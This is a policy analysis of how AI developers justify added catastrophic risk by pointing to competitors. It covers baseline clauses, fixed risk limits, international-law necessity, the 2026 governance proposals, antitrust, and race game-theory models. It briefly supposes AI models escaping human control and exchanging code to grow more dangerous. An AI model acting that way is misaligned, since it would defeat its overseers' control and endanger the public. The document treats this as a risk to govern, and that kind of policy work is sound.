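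Some releases also cannot be reversed, even if they cause harm. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out that nobody can effectively withdraw an open-weight model, which anyone can download and keep.

The reply is that falling behind may also be irreversible, so permanence raises the stakes of holding back as well as of releasing. An authoritarian state with a decisive lead in AI might never give it up, and a catastrophe caused by a careless rival would be just as permanent as one caused by a careful company.

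The irreversibility argument still favours whichever choice leaves more options open. A developer that delays a release can reverse that decision the next day, but it cannot take back an open-weight model once it has published it. The argument is therefore strong against hurrying, but weaker against a developer that faces a real risk of losing its position for good. Such a developer should have to explain why a delay of weeks or months would have permanent effects.

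### How small increases add up

Suppose a rule allows each new model to be up to 10% riskier than the best models already available, on the grounds that so small an increase hardly matters. If the risk of catastrophe starts at 1 in 1,000 a year, it could rise to 1 in 909 after one release and about 1 in 390 after ten, with every release passing the test. A fixed limit of 1 in 1,000 would have blocked the first release.

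The table also shows the combined risk if five developers each follow this path, assuming that their risks are independent and that each new model replaces the developer's previous one.

| Releases by each developer | Yearly risk from one developer | Yearly risk from five developers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 200 |
| 5 | 1 in 620 | 1 in 125 |
| 10 | 1 in 390 | 1 in 78 |
| 20 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 30 |

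Even in the top row, where every developer is at a limit of 1 in 1,000, the public faces about five times that risk. A fixed limit for each developer therefore keeps each one's risk from climbing but does not cap the total risk. To hold the total at 1 in 1,000, a regulator would have to give each of the five developers a limit of about 1 in 5,000, and tighten it whenever another developer joined.

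*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* warns that using existing models as the baseline could make risk grow exponentially, as repeated increases of 10% would. It considers this especially bad for open-weight models, because each one stays in circulation and becomes part of the next comparison. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns of the same process and found that developers' policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use. It recommends that developers state their baseline and prepare to reduce total risk before it gets too high.

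In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least six of the 13 organisations with safety frameworks referred, explicitly or by implication, to comparisons that use a competitor's model as the baseline: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises Microsoft's framework for taking account of the open-weight models already available, which makes its risk assessment depend on how much risk other companies will tolerate.

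Williams and colleagues explain that a company seeking to lower its safeguards without raising the total risk has to establish that the rival's model is as dangerous as it looks, that the rival's safeguards are weaker, and that relaxing its own would make no meaningful difference. It will struggle to establish any of these. Anthropic could not tell for certain whether its own Claude Opus 4 had passed a danger threshold, so it is unlikely to know much more about a competitor's model. Rivals keep some safeguards secret, and companies have no rigorous way of measuring how well even their own safeguards work. A company under competitive pressure may also overrate its own precautions and underrate everyone else's.

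Even if the company gets all this right, the total may not stay the same. A terrorist may not know which model has the weakest filters and may use the most famous one. Switching to another model can be difficult, particularly from a commercial service to an open-weight model that he has to run himself. Two models with different strengths may help him more together than either alone. Harm from faulty medical advice grows with the number of people who receive it, so a second careless company adds victims. Two models that escaped human control might also make each other more dangerous, for example by exchanging code.

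Williams and colleagues expect standards to fall in one of two ways. In a "race to the bottom", one company abandons a safeguard and the others quickly follow, so the least responsible company sets the standard for everybody. In the "boiling frog" version, each company makes small concessions that look reasonable by themselves, and nobody notices their combined effect. Both are predictions about what the clauses could lead to, and Williams and colleagues report no case of either.

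Defenders of moving baselines can rightly argue that if dangerous help is already freely available and nobody can withdraw it, measuring a new model against the tools of 2023 exaggerates the harm that model will do. A company can accept this forecast of one model's effects and still keep a fixed limit, because how much risk a model adds is a separate question from how much risk the world should carry. The companies' comparisons measure only the added risk. If nobody is responsible for the total, it can rise without anyone having decided that it should.

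### Who wants a fixed limit, and how firmly

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one of the plainest statements of this view to the UN Security Council on 23 September 2026, even though his company has a competitor clause. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*, he argued that no level of catastrophic risk is acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it will stay under human control.

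Taken literally, that is a limit of zero, which no developer could prove it had met. He probably meant that a risk of even 0.1% is too high. Two weeks later, Altman said in an interview that the world should accept some hacks, scams and other misuse in exchange for the benefits of AI (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*). He wanted people to accept "bounded risks" that they understand, but not "the really catastrophic risk". This is close to HSE's scheme, which has a tolerable region and rules out any risk above it.

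OpenAI's written policy works differently. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* announced the company's competitor clause in April 2025, and in May 2026 OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Suppose a rival's model has created a 0.1% chance of catastrophe. That risk is already intolerable by Altman's standard, but under the clause it becomes part of the baseline, and OpenAI may relax its safeguards if it meets the clause's conditions.

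The two positions are compatible if Altman was describing what the world should tolerate and the clause describes what OpenAI may do until governments act. In that case, his statement does not commit OpenAI to a limit of its own. Anthropic's position has a similar gap. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) quotes Amodei telling the same meeting that Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make sure each release is safe. But Anthropic's policy makes its promises to delay depend on competitors. ABC News also reported that both companies had released new models in the week since their first calls to slow frontier AI development.

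Critics outside the companies are firmer. On 18 November 2026 the Future of Life Institute publicised a statement condemning Anthropic for pursuing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The signatories included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the writer Rutger Bregman, xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, and several Nobel laureates. They called on people to reject Anthropic's "reckless bid for technological dominance".

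The statement does not mention a numerical limit, and its signatories may disagree about what should replace Anthropic's plans. The institute's two leaders went further in their own comments. Max Tegmark, its chair, accused Anthropic of warning the public about uncontrollable systems while advertising to investors its progress towards building them. Anthony Aguirre, its president, wanted the company to stop at once. The institute also cited Anthropic's decision in February to abandon its promise to pause as evidence that the company had "voided safety commitments".

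Other critics of that decision object more narrowly that people relied on the promise while it lasted, and that breaking it makes the next agreement between companies harder to believe. They credit Anthropic with announcing the change openly, and they do not insist that it should have paused whatever the consequences. They think much of a fixed limit's value comes from rivals and governments being able to count on it.

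Williams and colleagues are the most cautious of the critics. They think marginal risk is generally a sensible measure, but they object to using competitors as the baseline. They argue that nobody should accept this practice as normal without much more analysis and public discussion, though they do not ask for a ban.

### What the number might be

People who want a limit have mostly described it in words rather than numbers. The Future of Life Institute's conditions for lifting a ban contain no probability, and Altman named figures he would reject but none he would accept. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* invites any developer that thinks the chance of catastrophe is acceptably low to publish its estimate so that others can criticise it. Developers mostly set their thresholds by what a model can do, so anyone who wants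 a probability has to borrow one from another industry.

| Source of the figure | Limit | How to apply it to AI | Result per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| HSE, large industrial accidents | 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths or more | Treat a developer as one industrial site | 1 in 5,000 |
| HSE, risk to a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | Treat extinction as a risk of death to each person | 1 in 10,000 |
| American aviation, failures that prevent safe flight and landing | 1 in a billion per flight-hour | Treat a model as one aircraft that never lands | About 1 in 114,000 |
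| HSE, large accidents, scaled by deaths | 1 in 5,000 for 50 deaths | Make the limit stricter in proportion to the death toll | 1 in 500 million for 5 million deaths |

The second row has the simplest justification. If a catastrophe would kill everyone, each person's chance of dying in it equals the chance that it happens, so the limit for one member of the public is also a limit for the event. This limit is lenient because it treats the death of everyone as no worse than eight billion separate deaths.

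The aviation figure that Ziosi and colleagues quote applies to each aircraft, so the total number of failures it permits depends on how many aircraft are flying. If 10,000 were always in the air, the limit would allow about one such failure every 11 years across the fleet. A frontier model may be running in millions of copies at once. If a regulator counted each copy as an aircraft, the same standard would permit about nine failures a year for every million copies, which would be absurd for a catastrophe.

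The limits in the table differ by a factor of 100,000, and tests of a model could not come close to confirming that it meets the strictest. But the choice among them may matter less than that range suggests. The Future of Life Institute quotes Evan Hubinger, a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, as putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Spread evenly, that is about 1% a year, or 100 times HSE's limit for a member of the public. His estimate covers AI from every developer, and other experts would give much lower ones, but anyone who accepts it must conclude that the industry exceeds every one of these limits.

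### If only careful developers obey

The weak point of a fixed limit is that careless companies may ignore it. In the earlier invented example, rivals create a 5% risk of catastrophe if the careful developer holds back. If the careful developer releases its model, it adds a 1% risk but makes its rivals safer, so the total falls to about 4.5%. A limit of 1 in 1,000 forbids that release. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, obeying the limit leads to 40 million more deaths on average. A supporter of fixed limits has to accept this or explain why the example is misleading.

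One explanation is that the 5% results from the developers' own decisions. Suppose five developers each plan a release that adds a 1% risk, and each believes that it is the careful one. Each sees a 4% risk from the other four and concludes that its own restraint would achieve little. If they all go ahead, the total risk is about 5%, compared with about 0.5% if they all kept to 1 in 1,000. Each developer cites its rivals' risk as the reason for its own release, but that risk comes from releases that the rivals justify in the same way.

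Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, similarly told the Security Council that the race was "not a law of nature" but the product of the companies' own choices (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He said "They can" in response to the companies' claim that they would slow down if they could.

Altman agreed, at least about OpenAI. He told the Council that beating other companies was no reason to make rash decisions, and that OpenAI did not believe it was locked into a race. He also said it had slowed down alone before and would do so again. After these statements, it would be hard for OpenAI to claim that its competitors left it no choice.

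Employees of these companies are less sure that a single company could do it. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 of them wrote that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing all frontier AI development together. If they are right, Bengio's point holds for the companies as a group but is little help to the first company to stop.

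Aguirre's advice to that company is to stop work on recursive self-improvement immediately and push for binding laws that make its competitors stop too. This is more practical than closing down, because Anthropic could keep selling its existing models and publishing safety research, and a costly pause might persuade legislators more than another warning would. But the plan works only if the laws take effect before less careful companies take the lead. The day before Altman and Amodei spoke, President Trump had told the UN that the United States "rejects" global attempts to regulate AI, so a developer that stopped could not count on a quick agreement.

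A developer could instead apply the fixed limit only to the risk it adds. It would not have to shut down because others had already made the world too dangerous, and it would know in advance which of its own models it could not release. This would still rule out the release in the example, and sometimes that would be a mistake. The case for accepting such mistakes is that the alternative lets each company exceed the limit based on its own guess about its rivals. A company that wants to release a model has an incentive to guess that its rivals are dangerous.

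## The case for letting only public authorities grant exceptions

Supporters of a third view accept that competition may sometimes justify more risk, but they want a public authority, rather than a competitor, to decide when it does. They also want common rules that slow every developer down, so that fewer companies have a reason to ask for an exception.

A developer can only guess how dangerous a rival's unreleased model is, but a public authority with evaluators inside both companies could test both models. If the rival's model turned out to be dangerous, the authority could order the rival to hold it back, and the careful developer would no longer need an exception. Good reasons for an exception should therefore be rare when both companies answer to the same government, though foreign rivals are a harder case.

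### What a common wait would cost

The title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) refers to a game theory problem in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, although both would be better off if they cooperated. A developer can win customers by releasing early if its rivals wait, and will lose customers by waiting if they release early.

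A common rule reduces how much a developer loses by waiting. In the earlier invented example, a six-week delay cost a developer $7.8 billion, of which $7 billion went to competitors. If every competitor had to wait as long before releasing a comparable model, the developer would keep most of that $7 billion, and the delay would cost it about $0.8 billion. Its own loss would then be about the same as the country's. Although the model would be just as dangerous, the death toll at which the developer had to wait would therefore fall from about 325,000 to about 33,000, and it would lose most of its excuse for releasing sooner.

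The saving depends on which companies the rule covers. If it leaves out one strong competitor, customers can switch to that competitor, and much of the original cost returns.

### Necessity in international law

International lawyers have long argued about when a state may break a rule to prevent something worse. The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, gave the usual answer in Article 25 of its articles on state responsibility (2001). A state that has broken an obligation may plead necessity only if it meets all of these conditions:

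- Breaking the obligation was the only way to protect an essential interest against "a grave and imminent peril".
- Doing so did not seriously impair an essential interest of the states to which it owed the obligation, or of the international community as a whole.
- The obligation itself does not exclude the plea.
- The state did not contribute to the situation.

The articles are not a treaty, but international courts treat Article 25 as customary law, which binds states whether or not they have signed anything. It does not bind companies, and a developer that drops a voluntary safety promise has not broken international law, so the article is only an analogy here. The analogy is useful because the article's drafters faced a similar problem. They had to allow for real emergencies without letting every state declare one whenever a rule became inconvenient.

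The leading case concerned two dams on the Danube. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed by treaty to build them together, one at Gabčíkovo in what is now Slovakia and the other downstream at Nagymaros in Hungary. Hungary stopped work in 1989 and later pleaded "ecological necessity", arguing that the project threatened Budapest's drinking water and life in the river.

The International Court of Justice rejected Hungary's plea of necessity in its 1997 Gabčíkovo–Nagymaros judgment, applying an earlier draft of Article 25. It accepted that Hungary had an essential interest in its environment, but held that a state pleading necessity "is not the sole judge" of whether it has met the conditions. Supporters of the third view want to apply the same principle to AI developers.

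The Court found Hungary's fears serious but too uncertain. It said a distant danger can count as imminent only if the evidence at the time shows it is certain and inevitable. Hungary also had alternatives, such as purifying the river water for Budapest and adding gravel below the dam to stop the riverbed from eroding. These would have cost more, but the extra cost did not make breaking the treaty necessary.

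Hungary had also helped to bring the situation about by signing the treaty and by agreeing, in February 1989, to speed up the works that it suspended three months later. The Court said that this would have barred Hungary from relying on necessity even if it had proved everything else.

Czechoslovakia then responded to Hungary's breach by diverting most of the Danube into a canal on its own territory. The Court held that this was unlawful because it was out of proportion to the injury, so Hungary's breach did not entitle Czechoslovakia to do whatever it thought the situation required.

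### Developers who joined the race

If a developer had to satisfy similar conditions before releasing a model that exceeded a safety limit, protecting the public from a catastrophe would count as an essential interest, but market share would not. A fear that some rival might soon be careless would not qualify, because it would lack evidence. The developer would also have to show that less dangerous options would not work, such as warning the government, giving the rival its safety techniques, or releasing the model only to people who defend computer networks.

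The condition about other people's interests is even harder to meet. A frontier model can endanger people in every country, so an unsafe release could impair an interest of the international community as a whole. The developer might reply that its release serves those people by lowering the total risk. That may be true, but they would want someone other than the developer to check.

On the last condition, AI companies are in a fairly similar position to Hungary. The leading developers knew that AI might be dangerous, chose to enter the field anyway, and now cite its speed as a reason for going faster. Amodei admits that being ahead speeds up the field. OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in 2022 set off much of the present commercial competition.

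A developer can object that the race would have happened without it. The Commission's commentary on Article 25 gives this objection some support, because a contribution must be "sufficiently substantial" and not merely incidental. A start-up that has just released its first model has probably contributed little, while OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have contributed a great deal. Applied strictly, the condition would therefore bar the established companies from pleading necessity, but not newcomers, who may have less experience of making models safe.

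Tribunals also find it difficult to assess whether a party contributed to the emergency it invokes. Foreign investors sued Argentina over emergency measures it took during its 2001 financial crisis. The tribunal in *CMS v Argentina* (2005) found that the government's own policies had contributed substantially to the crisis and rejected its plea of necessity. In *LG&E v Argentina* (2006), a different tribunal found no proof of such a contribution to the same crisis and excused Argentina from liability for a period of about 17 months. Working out how much one company contributed to an AI race would be no easier.

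Barring contributors has a more basic problem. If an early release really would prevent a catastrophe, forbidding it because the developer behaved badly years ago would punish the public. The third view avoids this because a company that helped start the race could not excuse itself, but could still ask for permission from an authority that did not start it.

Even when a state's plea succeeds under international law, its duty revives when the emergency ends, and it may still owe compensation. An authority could attach the same terms to an AI exception. For example, it could require the developer to restore the safeguard when the rival's model is withdrawn, and keep the developer liable for any harm in the meantime. The authority could base the exception document on military exemption certificates.

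### Who decides under the current proposals

In 2026, AI companies, their employees and the White House proposed ways to govern the pace or safety of frontier AI. The European Union already had rules on when a developer may accept a serious risk. These proposals and the EU rules differ mainly in who makes the decision.

| Proposal or rule | Who judges the risk | What that judge can stop |
|---|---|---|
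| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Nobody yet | Nothing yet |
| White House accord, September 2026 | The company, its auditor and a committee of its board | Whatever the company lets them stop |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | A government agency, with licensed testers | Releases and training runs |
| OpenAI's proposal, November 2026 | Not stated | Not stated |
| EU code of practice, July 2025 | The company, supervised by the European Commission | Development, release and use |

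**The employees' letter** asked only for preparation. Its signatories requested "technical and governance tools" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026) for a slowdown if one ever became necessary (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI supported the letter and offered to contribute to government-led work alongside other companies and open-source developers, in a statement reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post on Mowshowitz's blog. The post argues that cooperation has to be prepared early, because otherwise it will be impossible when the world needs it or will happen through much worse mechanisms.

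That argument is persuasive but incomplete. An authority cannot make an informed decision about an exception if it cannot test a model or check that a developer has stopped training one. But the signatories did not specify who would use the tools, or when.

The White House accord gave the decision to the companies. President Trump signed it on 29 September with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an independent outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the company's board receives all the reports and makes sure the problems are fixed.

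An outside auditor is better than a company assessing its own work, but the last layer of oversight is still part of the company, and its directors have a duty to the shareholders. The signatories of a voluntary White House AI safety accord declared that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely" (Deutscher, 2026, *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*). The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves". The accord mentions possible future laws only vaguely. Amodei signed it and told reporters that it was "a start".

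Amodei's proposals give government much more power. In his first essay, in September, he suggested that democratic governments and industry govern the pace of AI together. In the second, he turned this idea into an outline for legislation.

*AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter article on the second essay, describes how the law would work. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model when they began training it or using it internally, because even an unreleased model can be stolen or malfunction. Government agencies, or testers they license, would check for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks. The government could then block a release or an internal training run. Amodei wants the government to follow a defined administrative process so that its decisions are not arbitrary or secret.

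In September, Amodei considered two ways of slowing frontier AI development. Regulators could limit the computing power that companies spend on making models more capable, or block any model that reached a certain level of capability without matching safeguards. He now prefers the second, because it lets a company continue if it makes its model safer. This approach would also suit a system of exceptions, since the agency would already know which safeguard was missing and could ask what the company would need to provide it.

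The outline also includes a waiting period before a company uses a much stronger model to help build the next one. During the wait, evaluators could look for faults before the model's work became part of its successor. Parekh (2026) notes in a companion article that Amodei proposes a legally required wait of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier" and covers only research aimed at improving future models' capabilities.

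The gap between 14 days and 60 is some evidence for the third view. Amodei runs the company and could choose a longer wait at any time. Instead, he wants the law to require a wait at least four times as long, which suggests he thinks a longer wait is right but too expensive to adopt alone. He may also want to test the idea on a small scale first.

**OpenAI's proposal** came out on the same day as Amodei's second essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would agree on the limits and could raise them as safety methods improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI argues the rules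 must be shared so that cautious companies do not fall behind.

OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions of the next word or fragment are, on average, as uncertain as an even choice among ten possibilities, so lower is better. The score takes little computation and changes smoothly as models improve, which is useful in an agreement between rivals. But it does not measure danger directly. Two models with the same perplexity could differ greatly in how dangerous they are if only one had received extra training to act as an agent. Scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same text and counting method, so somebody independent would have to run the test.

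OpenAI did not name that body. As Constantin points out, it also did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that developers obeyed, or what would happen to those that didn't. It did say that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. Until society has a way to do so, the proposal leaves the companies to decide together instead of separately.

**The EU code of practice** is the only one of these already connected to binding law. Independent experts wrote it for the European Commission, and a developer can sign it to show that it complies with the AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models. As of August 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had signed, xAI had signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta had refused.

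Signatories must say in advance how they will decide whether each systemic risk is acceptable. Systemic risks are large-scale harms that the most capable models could cause, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of control. For the main risks, signatories define measurable tiers based at least on the model's capabilities, including one tier the model has not yet reached. They must leave a safety margin because tests can miss abilities and users can get around safeguards. They may proceed only if they find both the individual risks and the overall risk acceptable. Otherwise they must first reduce the risks and, if necessary, withhold, restrict or recall the model.

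The code has no provision for going ahead with an unacceptable risk because a rival has done so. However, the developer writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so it could try to account for competition there by judging risk relative to rivals' models. As a check, the Commission can question the developer's reasoning and, under the AI Act, order it to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This resembles HSE's scheme, in which the duty holder makes the first judgment and the regulator can overrule it.

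### Whether incumbents would write the rules

Amodei's plan has had little support in the US administration. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies use regulation to protect themselves from competitors. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a generally unfavorable reception outside Anthropic.

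The worry is reasonable. A team of resident evaluators might cost much the same at a company with 200 employees as at one with 5,000, so the expense would be a far heavier burden for the smaller company. The companies that signed the White House accord also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards, and developers outside that group will have less say in them. A company may sincerely believe in the standard it proposes and still benefit because it already meets that standard.

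Some details of Amodei's proposal count against this objection. A waiting period for models that advance the frontier would mainly delay whichever company is ahead and give the others time to catch up. He also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws than the federal one, and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company trying to protect itself would usually ask for the opposite on both points. Licensed testing, however, is more open to abuse, because an agency could set requirements that only the current leaders have the staff to meet.

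Limiting the rules to models above a high capability threshold would spare most small companies, but not a new company about to reach the frontier, which is the competitor incumbents have most reason to fear. The agency would therefore need staff and money that did not come from the leading developers, and would have to publish its reasons. Even an imperfect agency might be less captured than the present arrangement, in which most developers write and apply their own rules.

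### Antitrust law

Rivals that agree to delay their products may break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement not to sell a better model until next year looks very much like one.

Good intentions would not necessarily protect an agreement between AI developers from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The US Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. AI developers who defended their agreement by saying that racing was dangerous would be making a similar argument.

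Courts have reason to be suspicious when competitors agree to cooperate on safety, because the agreement can become a promise that none of them will spend more on safety than the others. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the large American carmakers of using a joint research arrangement to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

Informal approval from the White House would not give AI developers antitrust immunity either. In *United States v Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that officials had known about and approved their scheme to support prices, but the Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity. The White House accord is probably safe where it covers audits and technical standards, which competitors may usually discuss, but agreeing on release dates would be much riskier.

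This objection is much stronger against a private agreement than against a public rule. If Congress imposed a 60-day wait, companies could comply without agreeing on anything with their competitors. They are also allowed to lobby together for such a law. Amodei's plan would therefore raise few antitrust problems. OpenAI's plan carries more antitrust risk because it calls for developers to agree on limits and, as Parekh notes, gives the government no role. Congress could still permit a private agreement under official supervision. The Defense Production Act already gives companies an antitrust defence for certain voluntary agreements that the government has approved for national defence.

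### Governments that are racing too

The third view assumes that a public authority has less to gain from an exception than a company does. The US Department of War's memorandum describes military AI as a race and directs officials to remove obstacles, and Trump has told the UN that the United States rejects global attempts to regulate AI. Such a government might grant exceptions more freely than a cautious company would. It would also have trouble arguing under Article 25 that a race it had encouraged left it no choice.

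Supporters can reply that the authority need not be the part of government that wants to win. A regulator with its own legal duties could decide, the defence department would have to apply like anyone else, and courts could review the decision. Letting states set stricter rules, as Amodei wants, would add a second check, because California could forbid something that a federal agency had allowed. Officials still wouldn't be neutral, but they would have to give reasons to people who could remove them or overturn the decision.

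The United States has not yet created such a regulator. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and Parekh reports that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. He notes that it would still need the president's signature.

### If China does not join

An American law would not bind Chinese developers. If they carried on while American companies waited, careful countries could lose their lead to less careful ones, just as careful companies could without a common rule.

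Much of the pressure on American companies comes from one another, which weakens the objection. Amodei writes that these companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A national law would remove that part of the pressure even if China did nothing.

How much waiting to use new models would weaken the United States' position relative to China depends on the size of the American lead. Suppose the lead is six months, every wait delays American progress by its full length, and China never waits. Two waits of 90 days would use up the lead, as would 13 waits of 14 days. These assumptions are pessimistic, since American researchers could keep working with their older models during each wait. Even so, a government could not impose long waits on every new model indefinitely without either a larger lead or some agreement with China.

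Amodei wants to pursue both, and he welcomes the hotline the United States has set up with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could warn each government about an accident that has already happened. But an American authority would need to know a Chinese model's capabilities before its release to decide whether the model justifies an exception at home. Unlike any company, the authority could draw on intelligence agencies, but their intelligence might be wrong, and it would still have to decide.

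## Whether holding back makes the world safer

A developer that releases a model to keep total risk down is predicting that its rivals would leave the public in more danger if it held back. Mathematical models of AI races bear on this prediction, and the leading developers' pauses and delays in 2026 also provide some evidence.

### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is random, and the team then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working well and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

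Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 minus its "enmity" towards the rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind who wins, while a team with an enmity of 1 considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no team can gain by changing only its own choice.

Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that trims its safety slightly becomes more likely to overtake its rivals, which is worth more to it the greater its enmity. It also becomes more likely to cause a disaster, but only in the races it would have won anyway. With five equal teams, that is one race in five. The team stops trimming when the gain equals the loss, which happens at:

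*safety = µ ÷ (enmity × number of teams)*

In the model, a team's safety level can be at most 1, and dropping every precaution adds 1 to its score. On the same scale, µ is the highest capability a team can have, so the larger µ is, the more the race depends on capability rather than shortcuts. Safety falls as more teams compete because each team becomes less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer from its own shortcuts, while a shortcut still helps it overtake a rival just as much.

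The formulas give these chances of disaster when µ is 2:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

In every row of the table, risk is lowest when teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. When capabilities are public, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the runner-up divided by its enmity, so it can be completely safe when far ahead but takes large risks when a rival is close behind. When teams know only their own capability, weak teams take risks that strong ones do not. Public knowledge is usually more dangerous than private knowledge, but it can be safer if shortcuts matter a great deal and enmity is low. Extra teams usually add risk,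 but they can reduce it if skill matters a great deal and knowledge is private, because a weak team that takes risks is then unlikely to win.

The finding about information depends on each team choosing its safety level only once. In the model, a leader that discovers a close rival cannot offer to slow down if the rival does, or wait to see how the rival behaves. Armstrong and colleagues also assume that the race has a single finish and that only the winner's AI can do harm, whereas developers have so far competed through a series of releases, any of which could be dangerous.

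The model's equations give little support to the fear that restraint backfires. Suppose no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, and one team becomes more careful while the others do not react. Its restraint may achieve nothing, but it cannot increase the risk, because the team either wins with a safer AI or loses to a rival that is no more dangerous than before.

### Two firms that can react to each other

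*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change their pace of development at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms face a chance of disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits rise with its own progress and fall with its rival's.

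The outcome depends on how dangerous racing is. If the danger is low, both firms earn more by racing than by slowing down together, so a slowdown cannot last. If the danger is moderate, each firm does best by matching its rival, whether the rival races or paces (keeps level with safety knowledge). If the danger is high, permanent racing is unstable, because a firm gains by slowing down for a while even if its rival never does.

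The boundaries of the middle range are:

*lower boundary = (1 − g) × (α − β)*

*upper boundary = (1 − g) × α*

Here g is the speed of safety progress as a fraction of a firm's top speed, α is the rate at which a firm's own progress raises its profits, and β is the rate at which its rival's progress lowers them. A firm that switches from pacing to racing speeds up by 1 − g. If both firms switch, each one's extra speed lowers the other's profits, so the gain depends on α − β. If the rival is already racing, the firm bears that loss whether or not it switches, so its gain from switching depends on α alone.

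In one of the paper's examples, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1 and the danger is 0.9. By its formulas, two evenly matched firms would each be worth about 16% more if both paced forever than if both raced. But a leader that waits for a rival that never slows down ends up worth about 1.5% less than if it had raced throughout. Whether pausing is sensible therefore depends on what the rival does once it has caught up.

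Seeing a rival's progress makes pacing easier to sustain here, whereas information has the opposite effect in *Racing to the Precipice*. Firms that can react to each other can sustain pacing if each threatens to race forever once the other stops pacing. If a firm can hide its progress until it deploys a model, it can build up a lead before its rival responds. In the middle range, pacing then survives only if the gap between development and deployment is short enough.

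These results depend on safety knowledge continuing to grow at the same rate during a pause. If safety research needs the newest models, as Anthropic suggests in arguing against a unilateral pause, pausing improves safety less than Fudenberg and Koh assume. They also assume that firms care about a disaster only because it would end their profits. If firms also cared about the harm to everyone else, pacing would be easier to sustain.

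In another paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), the same two economists modeled stopping as irreversible and assumed that it removes all further danger. The outcome then depends on trust, meaning each firm's confidence that the other is rational. If trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster, but two rational firms with high trust are very unlikely to race forever.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to two states that must either pause completely or race with a 15% risk of catastrophe. A state that knows exactly how much capability it needs to win may race confidently. If neither state knows this, both are unsure of winning, and a moratorium becomes more attractive to each. The 15% is an assumption, and a government that thought the risk was 1% would have much less reason to stop.

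### More firms sharing the same resources

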